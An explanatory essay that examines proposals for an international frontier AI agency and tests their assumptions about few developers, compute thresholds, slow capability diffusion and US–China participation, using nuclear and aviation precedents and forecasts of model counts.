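# Hidden assumptions behind proposals for an international frontier AI agency

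## What the proposals for an international AI agency asked for

An international frontier AI agency is a proposed body through which governments would jointly oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Scholars, companies and public officials have proposed versions of it since 2018, many of them modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-affiliated organisation that checks whether states are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. One version would do little more than bring governments together to draft voluntary guidelines, others would send inspectors into data centres, and one would outlaw advanced AI development everywhere except in a single laboratory. All of them start from the concern that the harms may cross borders. Someone in one country can use a model from another to help make a weapon or break into a computer network,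 and a government that regulates strictly may worry that its neighbour will not.

What an agency could see, count or forbid depends on how companies build these systems.

### How developers build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains one. The model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program for combining them. The weights start out random. During training, the developer feeds in text as a stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each next token, and a procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold a great deal of information about language, computer code and the world. The developer then trains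 the model further by rewarding it for following instructions and solving problems.

Ordinary processors are too slow for all this arithmetic, so developers use specialised AI chips that carry out many multiplications and additions at once, and link tens of thousands of them in a data centre. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. A model with one trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^25.

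That is just short of 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, which is the figure that comes up most often in AI regulation. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Reaching 10^26 would take about 8,000 years on one H100 or three months on 30,000 of them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 operations and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, which is ten thousand times as many as GPT-2 and a fifth of 10^26.

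Regulators like such numbers because the size of a training run is known in advance. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a rule based on what the model can do takes effect only after training. By then, someone may already have stolen or misused the model. A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, lets a government ask questions before the run starts. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. The threshold is a stand-in for capability, though, so it works only as well as training compute predicts what a model can do.

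Running a finished model is called inference, and it takes far less computation than training. By a similar rule of thumb, inference takes two operations per weight per token, so the trillion-weight model above could write a thousand-token page with 2 × 10^15 operations, which would take one chip a few seconds. Serving millions of users, or leaving a model to work for hours on one task, multiplies the computation needed, but the gap between training a model and using it remains very wide. This gap matters because the weights are only a file, which thieves can copy. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify.

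### Two agencies that served as models

The IAEA calls its checking work "safeguards". According to its *Safeguards Basics*, states declare the type, quantity, location and use of their nuclear material. Each facility also files an itemised list of the kind of material, the amount, the exact place and the physical form, along with any change since the last report, according to Krawec (2026) in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Material accounting then checks that what was there at the start, plus what came in, less what went out, equals what is there now. Inspectors visit to count fuel rods and containers, take their own measurements and, as NEI Magazine explains, compare the results with the declared figures. Between visits the IAEA relies on tamper-proof seals and cameras. About once a year its analysts compare all this with trade data, open sources and tips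 from other governments, and reach a conclusion about each state. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. It cannot punish a violation. As Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, it can only report one to its members and to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

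The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), also a UN agency, writes minimum standards for aviation and audits states, while national authorities license the crews and supervise the airlines. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), an audit can end in a "Significant Safety Concern", a finding that a state may be unable to oversee its own airlines, airports or aircraft properly. Other governments impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country falls short of ICAO standards, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if the issuing state meets those standards. ICAO also helps states fix the problems its audits find. After a critical audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there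 to train staff.

IAEA inspectors count fuel rods, while ICAO auditors assess whether a government can oversee its own airlines. Most proposed AI agencies lean towards one of these two approaches.

### Four kinds of proposed body

The least demanding kind is a scientific panel, which reports on the state of the science and leaves decisions to governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed one called the Commission on Frontier AI. The precedent was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research without prescribing policy. The paper acknowledged that the risks of advanced AI had no literature comparable to the 14,000 scientific papers used in the climate panel's recent assessment, and that governments might distort the findings to suit themselves.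 The paper's three other institutions were an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI much as the vaccine alliance Gavi spreads access to vaccines, and a joint project for safety research.

A standards agency goes further by setting rules, and it may certify that someone follows them. Olivia Erdélyi, a lawyer, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, suggested an early and mild version in 2018, an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith 2020) restated the plan. Governments, industry and academics would meet in a neutral country and issue non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. Erdélyi and Goldsmith chose this mild form because they thought AI was too new for states to agree on binding rules, and that states would be slow to hand over authority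 in anything that touched national security. They thought strong enforcement would probably become indispensable in the long run, and they pointed to the loose trade agreement that grew into the World Trade Organization. By 2020 they were also willing to let an existing body, such as the OECD or UNESCO, take on the job. The plan covers AI in general, from self-driving cars to medical diagnosis, and contains no compute threshold.

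Trager and colleagues used almost the same name, International AI Organization, for a much stronger body. It would certify *jurisdictions*, following the model of ICAO. To earn a certificate, a state would have to license frontier models above a certain training compute (for example, 10^24 operations), the firms that train such models, and data centres above a certain size (for example, 1,000 data-centre chips). National regulators would deal with the companies, which keeps foreign inspectors away from trade secrets. A state without the capacity to regulate them could ask the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf. The plan covers civilian AI only.

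Trager and colleagues would enforce certification through trade. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified places, and could refuse to export chips to those places. In the stronger variant, a state would keep its own certificate only if it had written these restrictions into its law. Punishing a rule-breaker usually requires some government to volunteer for the trouble and expense, but here the punishment would happen by default, and stopping it would take a collective effort. They acknowledge, however, that if one large market left, others might follow.

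An inspection agency would check compliance on site, where developers train or run models. The best-known call for one is *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than even a system of general human ability. Any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute would come under an international authority with the power to inspect systems, require audits, test against safety standards and restrict deployment. They gave no figure for the threshold. Companies could start voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Work below the threshold, including open-source projects, would not need licences or audits. The only method the post gives for finding projects above the threshold is tracking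 compute and energy use.

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher writing in September 2024, described many of the missing mechanisms. His International AI Agency would have the IAEA's three tasks: to develop safeguard standards, to monitor and inspect, and to promote research and shared access to the benefits. The agency would start monitoring by comparing what companies publish with what they have promised. It would then use cryptographic methods to check computation remotely without seeing its content. Finally, it would visit the largest data centres, perhaps only to check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring.

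Belfield's proposal is distinctive for its sanction, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of that treaty may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states outside IAEA safeguards. Members of the chips agreement would similarly withhold large quantities of the most advanced AI chips from any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield expected this to be effective because chips become outdated quickly, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. He also thought an agency of US allies was more likely than one that included China. He saw the difference between his agency, which would monitor projects, and the certifying body proposed by Trager and colleagues as a matter of degree.

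The fourth kind, a joint laboratory, would develop frontier AI itself on behalf of its member states. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an extreme version, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to train advanced AI. It would work in a highly secure facility, begin with models of about GPT-4's level, and move on to stronger ones only after showing that the current ones were safe. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block all other training runs above a set size, and the paper suggested a limit of 10^24 operations. That is a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so the ban would have covered a model already on sale. Members would share the scientific and economic returns. The paper left aside the politics of such a ban.

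An exclusive joint laboratory like this would still need an inspection agency. If training is legal in only one place, someone has to make sure it isn't happening elsewhere, so Wasil treats verification, the means by which parties check on one another, as essential to the scheme. Belfield also sketched a less drastic laboratory, a partnership of the United States, its allies and their companies that would gradually take in the remaining private projects.

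The thresholds in these plans were meant to change over time, but in different directions. Belfield wanted the threshold to rise so that it kept covering only the few largest training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted it to fall because better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Both positions are reasonable, but the first addresses the worry about burdening ordinary companies and the second addresses the worry about letting a dangerous model through.

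The more an agency is supposed to check or forbid, the more has to be true of the world for it to work. A worldwide ban therefore depends on far more assumptions than a panel that writes reports. Some authors acknowledged such assumptions. Belfield said a key assumption was that more compute would keep producing better models, and OpenAI's leaders remarked in passing that superintelligence was getting cheaper to build each year and that more and more groups were trying to build it. But the plans mostly take four premises as given: that frontier developers are few and easy to find, that computing power is a dependable point of control, that capabilities spread slowly from the leading developers to everyone else, and that the United States and China will both eventually join.

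## The argument for an agency, premise by premise

The stronger plans, those that would inspect, license or ban, rest on much the same line of reasoning, though their authors seldom set it out in full. Written as steps, it runs roughly like this:

Starting point: The most severe risks from AI come from frontier models.

Premise 1: Only a few developers can make such models, and outsiders can find out who and where they are.

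Premise 2: Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can count and withhold. The compute used in training is also a fair guide to how dangerous the model may be.

Premise 3: After one developer reaches a dangerous capability, others take long enough to catch up that rules can arrive first.

Premise 4: The United States and China will both take part, at once or later.

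Conclusion: An international agency that oversees these few developers can limit the severe risks.

This is a reconstruction, and several authors would reword or drop a step. Afina and Lewis (2023) questioned the starting point in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House. They saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and thought the worry was drawing attention away from documented harms, especially to minorities and people in developing countries. Anyone who agrees with them has little reason to want an inspection agency, even if there are few developers to inspect. But someone who does fear frontier models still needs the premises to conclude that an agency would help.

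The premise about chips assumes both that governments can track chips and that training compute predicts how dangerous a model is. Either claim could be true without the other, since governments might track every chip and still not know which training runs produce dangerous models, or smugglers might evade the tracking even if compute predicts danger very well.

### What fails without each premise

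"Few developers" can mean quite different numbers. Belfield had 5 to 10 very large companies in mind, while Hausenloy and colleagues cited compute researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that probably 30 and certainly fewer than 100 actors could gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model. The number affects how hard inspection would be. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage thought it might be very feasible to track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, because each takes a multibillion-dollar investment, but he expected the top 100 to be much harder.

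If governments cannot count chips or withhold them, the agency loses its main way of finding undeclared projects. It also loses the threat of withholding chips, which is the only penalty in Belfield's plan and one of two in the plan by Trager and colleagues. It could still inspect developers who volunteer, but they are probably not the ones to worry about. And if training compute is a poor guide to danger, a compute threshold will burden harmless projects and let dangerous ones through. The agency would then have to rely on testing finished models, which may be too late.

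The premise about slow spread depends on how fast AI capabilities spread compared with how fast governments can build an agency. Governments took decades to build the nuclear regime, and Belfield expects the path for AI to be similarly long. An agency could still arrive in time, even if today's capabilities spread first, because it only has to be working before the first capability dangerous enough to justify it reaches people who would misuse it. Suppose the diffusion lag, the time between the first model reaching a capability and a wider group being able to use it, is six months. Oversight of the leading developer then gives six months' warning, which is enough to patch a lot of software but far too little to negotiate a treaty.

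If the United States or China stays out, the rules will not bind developers there, and members will be slower to accept limits that a rival ignores. An agency can establish the facts about a state that rejects the rules, but other governments still have to decide what to do. Brundage uses Iran as an example. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran's nuclear programme, and the country was still bombed.

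### How the premises depend on one another

Most of the argument depends on compute. Belfield infers the small number of developers from the cost of training. If trends continued, he wrote, the largest run of 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 operations, ten thousand times his figure for GPT-4. It would need tens of millions of chips like the H100 and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. No start-up, university group or open-source project could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

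The same costs also slow the spread of frontier AI, as long as a latecomer has to repeat the training. But anyone who gets the weights can skip the training. So a slow spread also requires developers to keep their weights private and secure from theft, whatever happens to the price of chips.

Belfield treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for states to join the agency. The incentive lasts only while outsiders have no other source, which requires the supplying countries to keep cooperating. If China made enough good chips of its own, it would have one less reason to join.

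Because of these links, one trend can weaken several premises at once. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million two years later and $1 million two years after that. More organisations could afford to train it, and they could do so in smaller data centres that are harder to spot.

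The falling threshold that Hausenloy and colleagues wanted helps to keep compute useful as a guide to danger, but it undermines the claim that developers are few. As the threshold falls, fewer chips are needed to reach it, and an agency would have to watch more than a handful of companies. About 300 H100s could reach their suggested limit of 10^24 operations in three months. In the same time, 30 chips, or about four standard servers, could reach a limit ten times lower, and three chips could reach one a hundred times lower.

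The links between the premises also affect the odds that all four hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of holding. If they were independent, the chance that all four hold would be 0.8^4, or about 41%. Because they tend to hold or fail together, the chance would be higher, reaching 80% if they always did. But when one premise fails, others probably will too. For example, a designer cannot count on good chip controls to make up for a growing number of developers.

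### What the authors wrote about the premises

One plan modelled on the IAEA did not rely on compute. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would enforce a few "red lines". These would rule out weapons that lack meaningful human control, AI that nobody can control or contain, and AI that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. A register of AI systems might help with tracing, but he thought it unworkable at scale because it might have to list every computer program.

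The table compares his plan with six others. An "argument" is a reason in favour of the premise, and an "assertion" is a statement of the premise without a reason. A "reservation" is a caveat, and a "doubt" is a remark that counts against the premise.

| Proposal | Few, findable developers | Chips and compute | Slow spread | United States and China join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Doubt: "powerful states will likely have divergent preferences" |
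| Chesterman | Doubt: "disparate and competitive world of AI" | Not needed | Doubt, about weapons: "that technical gap will not last long" | Doubt: both are "especially wary of constraint by external bodies" |
| OpenAI | Doubt: "the number of actors building it is rapidly increasing" | Assertion: tracking it "could go a long way" | Doubt: "the cost to build it decreases each year" | Unsaid; mentions only "major governments around the world" |
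| Ho and colleagues | Doubt, for the longer term: "accessible to a large number of actors" | Assertion: "may make it easier to track significant AI efforts" | Doubt: last year's frontier models are "both outdated and widely available" | Reservation: monitoring would be "highly difficult" across "major geopolitical divides" |
| Trager and colleagues | Argument from cost: a cap "would only affect the leading AI firms" | Argument: capability "tends to scale smoothly with the amount of compute" | Doubt: "actors in many states will gain access" | Not needed at first: "Starting with a small set of actors may be necessary" |
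| Hausenloy and colleagues | Assertion: "a handful of U.S.-based AI companies" | Argument: "easily detectable and already monitored"; reservation: efficiency "could begin to overturn this assumption" | Doubt: "accessibility will increase" | Assertion that they could champion it; feasibility left aside |
| Belfield | Argument from cost: "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world" | Argument: many supply steps "only have 1-3 companies"; reservation: a "key assumption" | Argument from cost: "out of reach for almost any company in the world" | Postponed: "Agreements with adversaries" come last |

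These authors do disclose some of their assumptions. Belfield says his plans would be much less attractive if scaling stopped working, electricity were hard to concentrate in one place, algorithms improved greatly, or training were spread across distant sites. Trager and colleagues say in a footnote that better algorithms may let teams with older chips build harmful systems. But the proposals mostly lack a design that would still work if these caveats came true.

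The post by OpenAI's leaders is the oddest case because the trends it cites against trying to stop superintelligence would also make its proposed agency's job harder. The leaders argue that, with costs falling and the number of builders growing, stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. A fair reply is that supervising a technology is easier than stopping it, since a developer who can get permission has less reason to hide, but this applies only to developers who expect to pass the inspection.

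The premise that capabilities will spread slowly has the least support. Belfield's argument from cost comes closest to defending it, but applies only to those who train their own models. Trager and colleagues expect many states to gain access to risky capabilities, and argue that an international body is needed because rules in two or three countries would not be enough. This is a good reason to want such a body, but it is also a reason to expect that the body would struggle.

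The proposals in the table also don't show that the United States and China will both join. The usual answer is to start without one of them. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could begin and that their trade restrictions would draw in the rest. Ho and colleagues point out that a small club decides faster but may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

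### Which kind of body needs which premise

A scientific panel needs almost none of these premises to hold. If there are hundreds of frontier developers, or if capabilities spread within weeks, the panel can report that. It does need experts whom governments will listen to, and some protection from those governments. Ho and colleagues thought the panel's aim worthwhile in most circumstances, though they doubted that a politically broad panel could always reach consensus. The non-binding standards that Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed need little more than governments willing to talk.

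A standards agency needs something to offer or withhold. In the plan by Trager and colleagues that is mainly trade, so the agency needs members with large markets, though not necessarily both the United States and China. Customs officials would also have to recognise goods that contain AI from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues admit that supply chains can make AI products almost impossible for regulators to assess unless national agencies can rely on one another's standards. Certification would solve this problem for goods traded between members, but not for goods from outside. But national regulators would do most of the work, so growth in the number of developers would strain such an agency less than one that sends its own inspectors.

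An inspection agency must be able to find developers and count chips to know where to send inspectors. Without China, it could still operate among allies and report accurately on all of them, but whether those reports would make the world safer depends on who stays outside and how fast capabilities spread. Counting chips would also miss some violations, such as Brundage's example of a company that disables a safety feature because it was slowing down automated AI research. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thought it at least plausible that the equivalent step in AI could take hours or minutes.

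The argument for a joint laboratory with a monopoly depends on all four premises. *Taking control* (2023), which also calls for the MAGIC consortium, explains that a global cap on compute would let the laboratory avoid a dangerous race. The laboratory can therefore be careful only if nobody else is training large models. A single undetected rival or large country outside the treaty would put it back in a race while it was committed to going slowly. Its own research might also create risks. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that it could look for ways to get existing capabilities out of smaller models, and they acknowledge that these methods could make the largest models much stronger if they leaked.

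The nuclear precedent for a monopoly is discouraging. As Chesterman recounts, the United States, Britain and Canada proposed in 1946 that one international organisation should control all atomic power, from raw materials to power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted the West's motives and rejected the plan. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed nearly the opposite, spreading the technology widely to states that promised not to build bombs, and the IAEA grew out of that idea.

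Ho and colleagues suggest that their proposed partnership for sharing AI could also use its models to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure. They think this would help most if a premise of the argument failed and training became so cheap that many people could build dangerous models.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

*Global AI Governance and the United Nations* reports that international leaders suggest a global agency more often than any other kind of body. Its advocates tend to argue from the example of nuclear oversight, but nuclear specialists objected almost immediately. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, accepted that safeguards give confidence that nobody is diverting nuclear material, but doubted that the model suited AI.

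Afina and Lewis gave the fullest reasons. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and leave such distinctive traces that a routine inspection can expose secret work from a tiny residue. AI, they argued, is essentially software, intangible and general-purpose, and it becomes even harder to contain once developers release models openly. They concluded that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI, and preferred a body like the UN's climate panel, along with staged product approval like that of the US Food and Drug Administration.

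The usual reply is that the equipment used to train a model is physical, even if the model is not. On this view, chips are the counterpart of fissile material. Belfield compares a training run to uranium enrichment, a long industrial process that an agency can monitor while it is happening. He adds that fewer companies make the equipment for AI. Goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. (Those figures compare equipment makers, so they don't show that chips are scarcer than fissile material itself.) Brundage makes the same case by noting that there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that dominates production of the most advanced chips, and one ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines TSMC relies on.

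The reply is a good answer to the claim that inspectors would have nothing to inspect. It is weaker on traces, because a chip keeps no residue of what it computed last month. As one substitute, Belfield describes sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Open release is a bigger gap. Belfield concedes that the finished model may well be intangible, and once its weights are public, it is too late to control the model through the chips that trained it.

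Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept the parallel between chips and nuclear inputs but think the important similarities end there. Their best point is that AI lacks the line between peaceful and military use that nuclear technology has. A power station can run on fuel that is unsuitable for bombs, so an agency can permit reactors and still object to enrichment towards bomb grade. A model that helps chemists find drugs, however, could also help someone make a nerve agent. Compute thresholds are an attempt to draw a line for AI, but 10^26 operations is a round number that regulators chose, whereas bomb-grade uranium is a physical requirement for a certain kind of weapon.

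Klyman and Piliero would therefore restrict what governments do with AI and worry less about who has it. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union kept their navies but agreed not to manoeuvre dangerously close to each other. A similar agreement could require countries to give notice of large training runs. It would not need AI to spread slowly, but it would depend even more on the United States and China being willing to sign.

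*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, argues against the parallel between chips and fissile material. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get without them. It contends that a few firms' hold on chipmaking is temporary, and that knowledge of how to do more with fewer chips will spread in any case. It adds that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

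That last observation partly supports the other side. If value rises gradually, keeping a rival a generation behind is worth something, even when keeping it out altogether is impossible. This holds for military or economic competition, but not for a fixed harm such as help with making a particular pathogen. Such a harm requires only a certain level of ability, and once a model with that ability is free to download, it no longer matters how far ahead the frontier has moved.

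## Are there only a few frontier developers, and can they be found?

The difference between keeping ahead of a rival and passing a fixed level of danger also matters for the premise that developers are few and easy to find. The premise can mean that few developers are at the very front, or that few have a model above some fixed level of danger. It usually also implies that outsiders can tell who these developers are and what they have built. In a marathon, the leading group may stay at five runners throughout, while the number who have passed the 10-kilometre mark keeps growing. Similarly, an agency that watches only the leading developers may always have few to monitor, but one that watches every developer past a fixed level of danger will have more over time.

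### Relative and fixed definitions

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute whose databases supply many of the public figures on this subject, uses both a relative and an absolute definition. It calls a model "frontier" if it ranked among the top five by training compute when it came out, and "large-scale" if its training took more than 10^23 operations. The choice of five is somewhat arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the cut-off at the top ten in September 2025, so the frontier later halved in size only because the definition changed.

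A definition like this guarantees that there are few frontier developers, however many companies are training large models. A more informative relative measure is the number of models within a set distance of the leader, such as those trained with at least a tenth as much compute. That number falls if the leader pulls further ahead and rises if others catch up.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the number of frontier models to 2028, along with the number of models above fixed thresholds of training compute. They started with the compute used for AI worldwide and assumed that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a detailed projection of chip supply and spending, and 6.3-fold, the growth in their historical data. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight. They assumed that 40% of the total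 compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They also assumed that each year's largest training run would use between 5% and 50% of that training compute, much as in the past.

To divide the compute among models of different sizes, they followed the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold increase in size accounted for about ten times as much compute in total. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of the compute. They then drew models at random for each size band until the band's compute ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

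| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 operations, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 operations, total by year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

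A running total can only rise, so yearly additions are a fairer comparison. Going by the medians, developers add 22 models trained with more than 10^25 operations in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The number of new models trained with nearly as much compute as the largest run hardly changes.

That flat bottom row follows largely from the method. Suppose the largest run takes 16% of a year's training compute, about the middle of the range Kumar and Manning used. Suppose also that all the models within a factor of ten of it take 90% in total, and that the average model in this group is about 40% as large as the largest. The group then has 0.9 / (0.16 × 0.4), or about 14 models, whether the year's total is 10^26 operations or 10^29. The forecast therefore depends on the leader continuing to take a similar share, and the group will shrink if one or two companies pull far ahead.

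Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% range. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years and some of the ranges were very wide. Later figures are more reassuring. Their median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest run by hand. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 such models, about halfway between the medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, and could not rule out another 22.

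Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result by projecting the cost of the largest run and then the spread of models below it. If past trends continue, there will be about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, but only about 11 new models in 2030 will come within a factor of ten of the largest run. The uncertainty is large, with Epoch's more extreme scenarios ranging from 61 to 528 models above 10^26 and from 3 to 56 within a factor of ten of the largest run. Both forecasts also draw on the same Epoch database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

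Still, the forecasts illustrate how the frontier can stay small while the number of models above a fixed compute threshold multiplies. Compute is only a proxy for danger. If reaching a given capability keeps taking less compute, the number of models above a fixed level of danger will grow faster than the table suggests.

Neither forecast covers the number of developers. The 33 models in Epoch's count come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Four more of the developers are American (Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Inflection) and three are Chinese (ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei). The other two are the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco, which few people would have named as an AI developer. At the same ratio of models to developers, the median forecast of 165 models in 2028 would mean 60 developers. That is probably too high, because established companies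 keep adding models while others drop out. But even 30 would be well above the 5 to 10 that Belfield had in mind.

The right definition of "frontier" depends on the harm an agency is meant to prevent. A new kind of danger will probably appear first in one of the strongest models, so an agency looking for new dangers can track only the leading developers and keep its workload steady. For a fixed harm, such as help with making a known pathogen, it has to track every developer whose models are capable enough. Belfield and others rely on the light workload of watching a few leaders, but a common reason for wanting an agency is the fixed harm that someone might use a model to help make a weapon.

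### The front in 2023 and in 2026

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI was still the only developer known to have passed that threshold when its leaders called for "something like an IAEA". By Kumar and Manning's count, there were four such models by the end of the year: two from OpenAI, one from Google and one from the start-up Inflection. The assumption that the frontier developers were a handful of American companies was therefore fairly accurate in 2023.

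There are still only a few developers at the very front. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the compute used by five leading developers, all of which belong to American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* describes a contest between just Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026). Kumar and Manning had expected more companies to train at the largest scale, and gave xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers. Of those, only xAI is among Epoch's five.

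Recent political events also suggest that there are only a few frontier developers. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea within nine hours. He describes these companies as the four biggest AI labs.

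On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists them as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the Accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

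These lists are decent evidence of who leads, but much weaker evidence that no other developer matters. Chinese developers were never likely to sign a White House document, and a company with little connection to Washington can still have a dangerous model. Nvidia also signed, though its main business is selling chips to the other signatories, so a list of signatories is not quite a list of frontier developers.

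A fixed definition covers developers in more countries. More than half of known models above 10^23 operations came from the United States as of September 2025, but a quarter came from China, and Epoch found that China's share was growing. Chinese laboratories are also close behind on capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu. Without help, the model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. It studied security patches that had not yet reached users and worked out which flaws they fixed. GLM 5.3 is not one of the leading models, but many governments would want an agency to know that it can do this.

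Developers can also come from outside the AI industry, as Aramco did. Suppose a social media company built a system that matched the leading models at mathematics. That skill would be harmless in itself, and the system might be ordinary at chemistry or hacking. But an agency that had based its register on public data from 2025 would probably have left the company out, and would not have thought to ask what else its models could do.

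### Cases that a register would miss

A company can fine-tune somebody else's model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour or add a skill. Fine-tuning the trillion-weight model from the earlier example on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10^20 operations, about 1/150,000 of the original training. A threshold of 10^24 or 10^26 operations for new training runs would not cover this, and the forecasts would not count the result as a new model. Epoch treats the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but it accepts that some variants matter in their own right. Kumar and Manning warn that their figures are too low if rules also cover companies that modify models.

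An agency should decide whether to register a fine-tuner based on how much more dangerous it has made the model. Epoch interpreted the discussions around the European Union's AI Act to mean that a fine-tuned version would need separate treatment only if it significantly changed the level of risk. That seems sensible, but someone has to test the new version to find out. An agency can make the original developer responsible for checking if the fine-tuning happens on that developer's servers, but there may be nobody to ask if the fine-tuner downloaded the weights.

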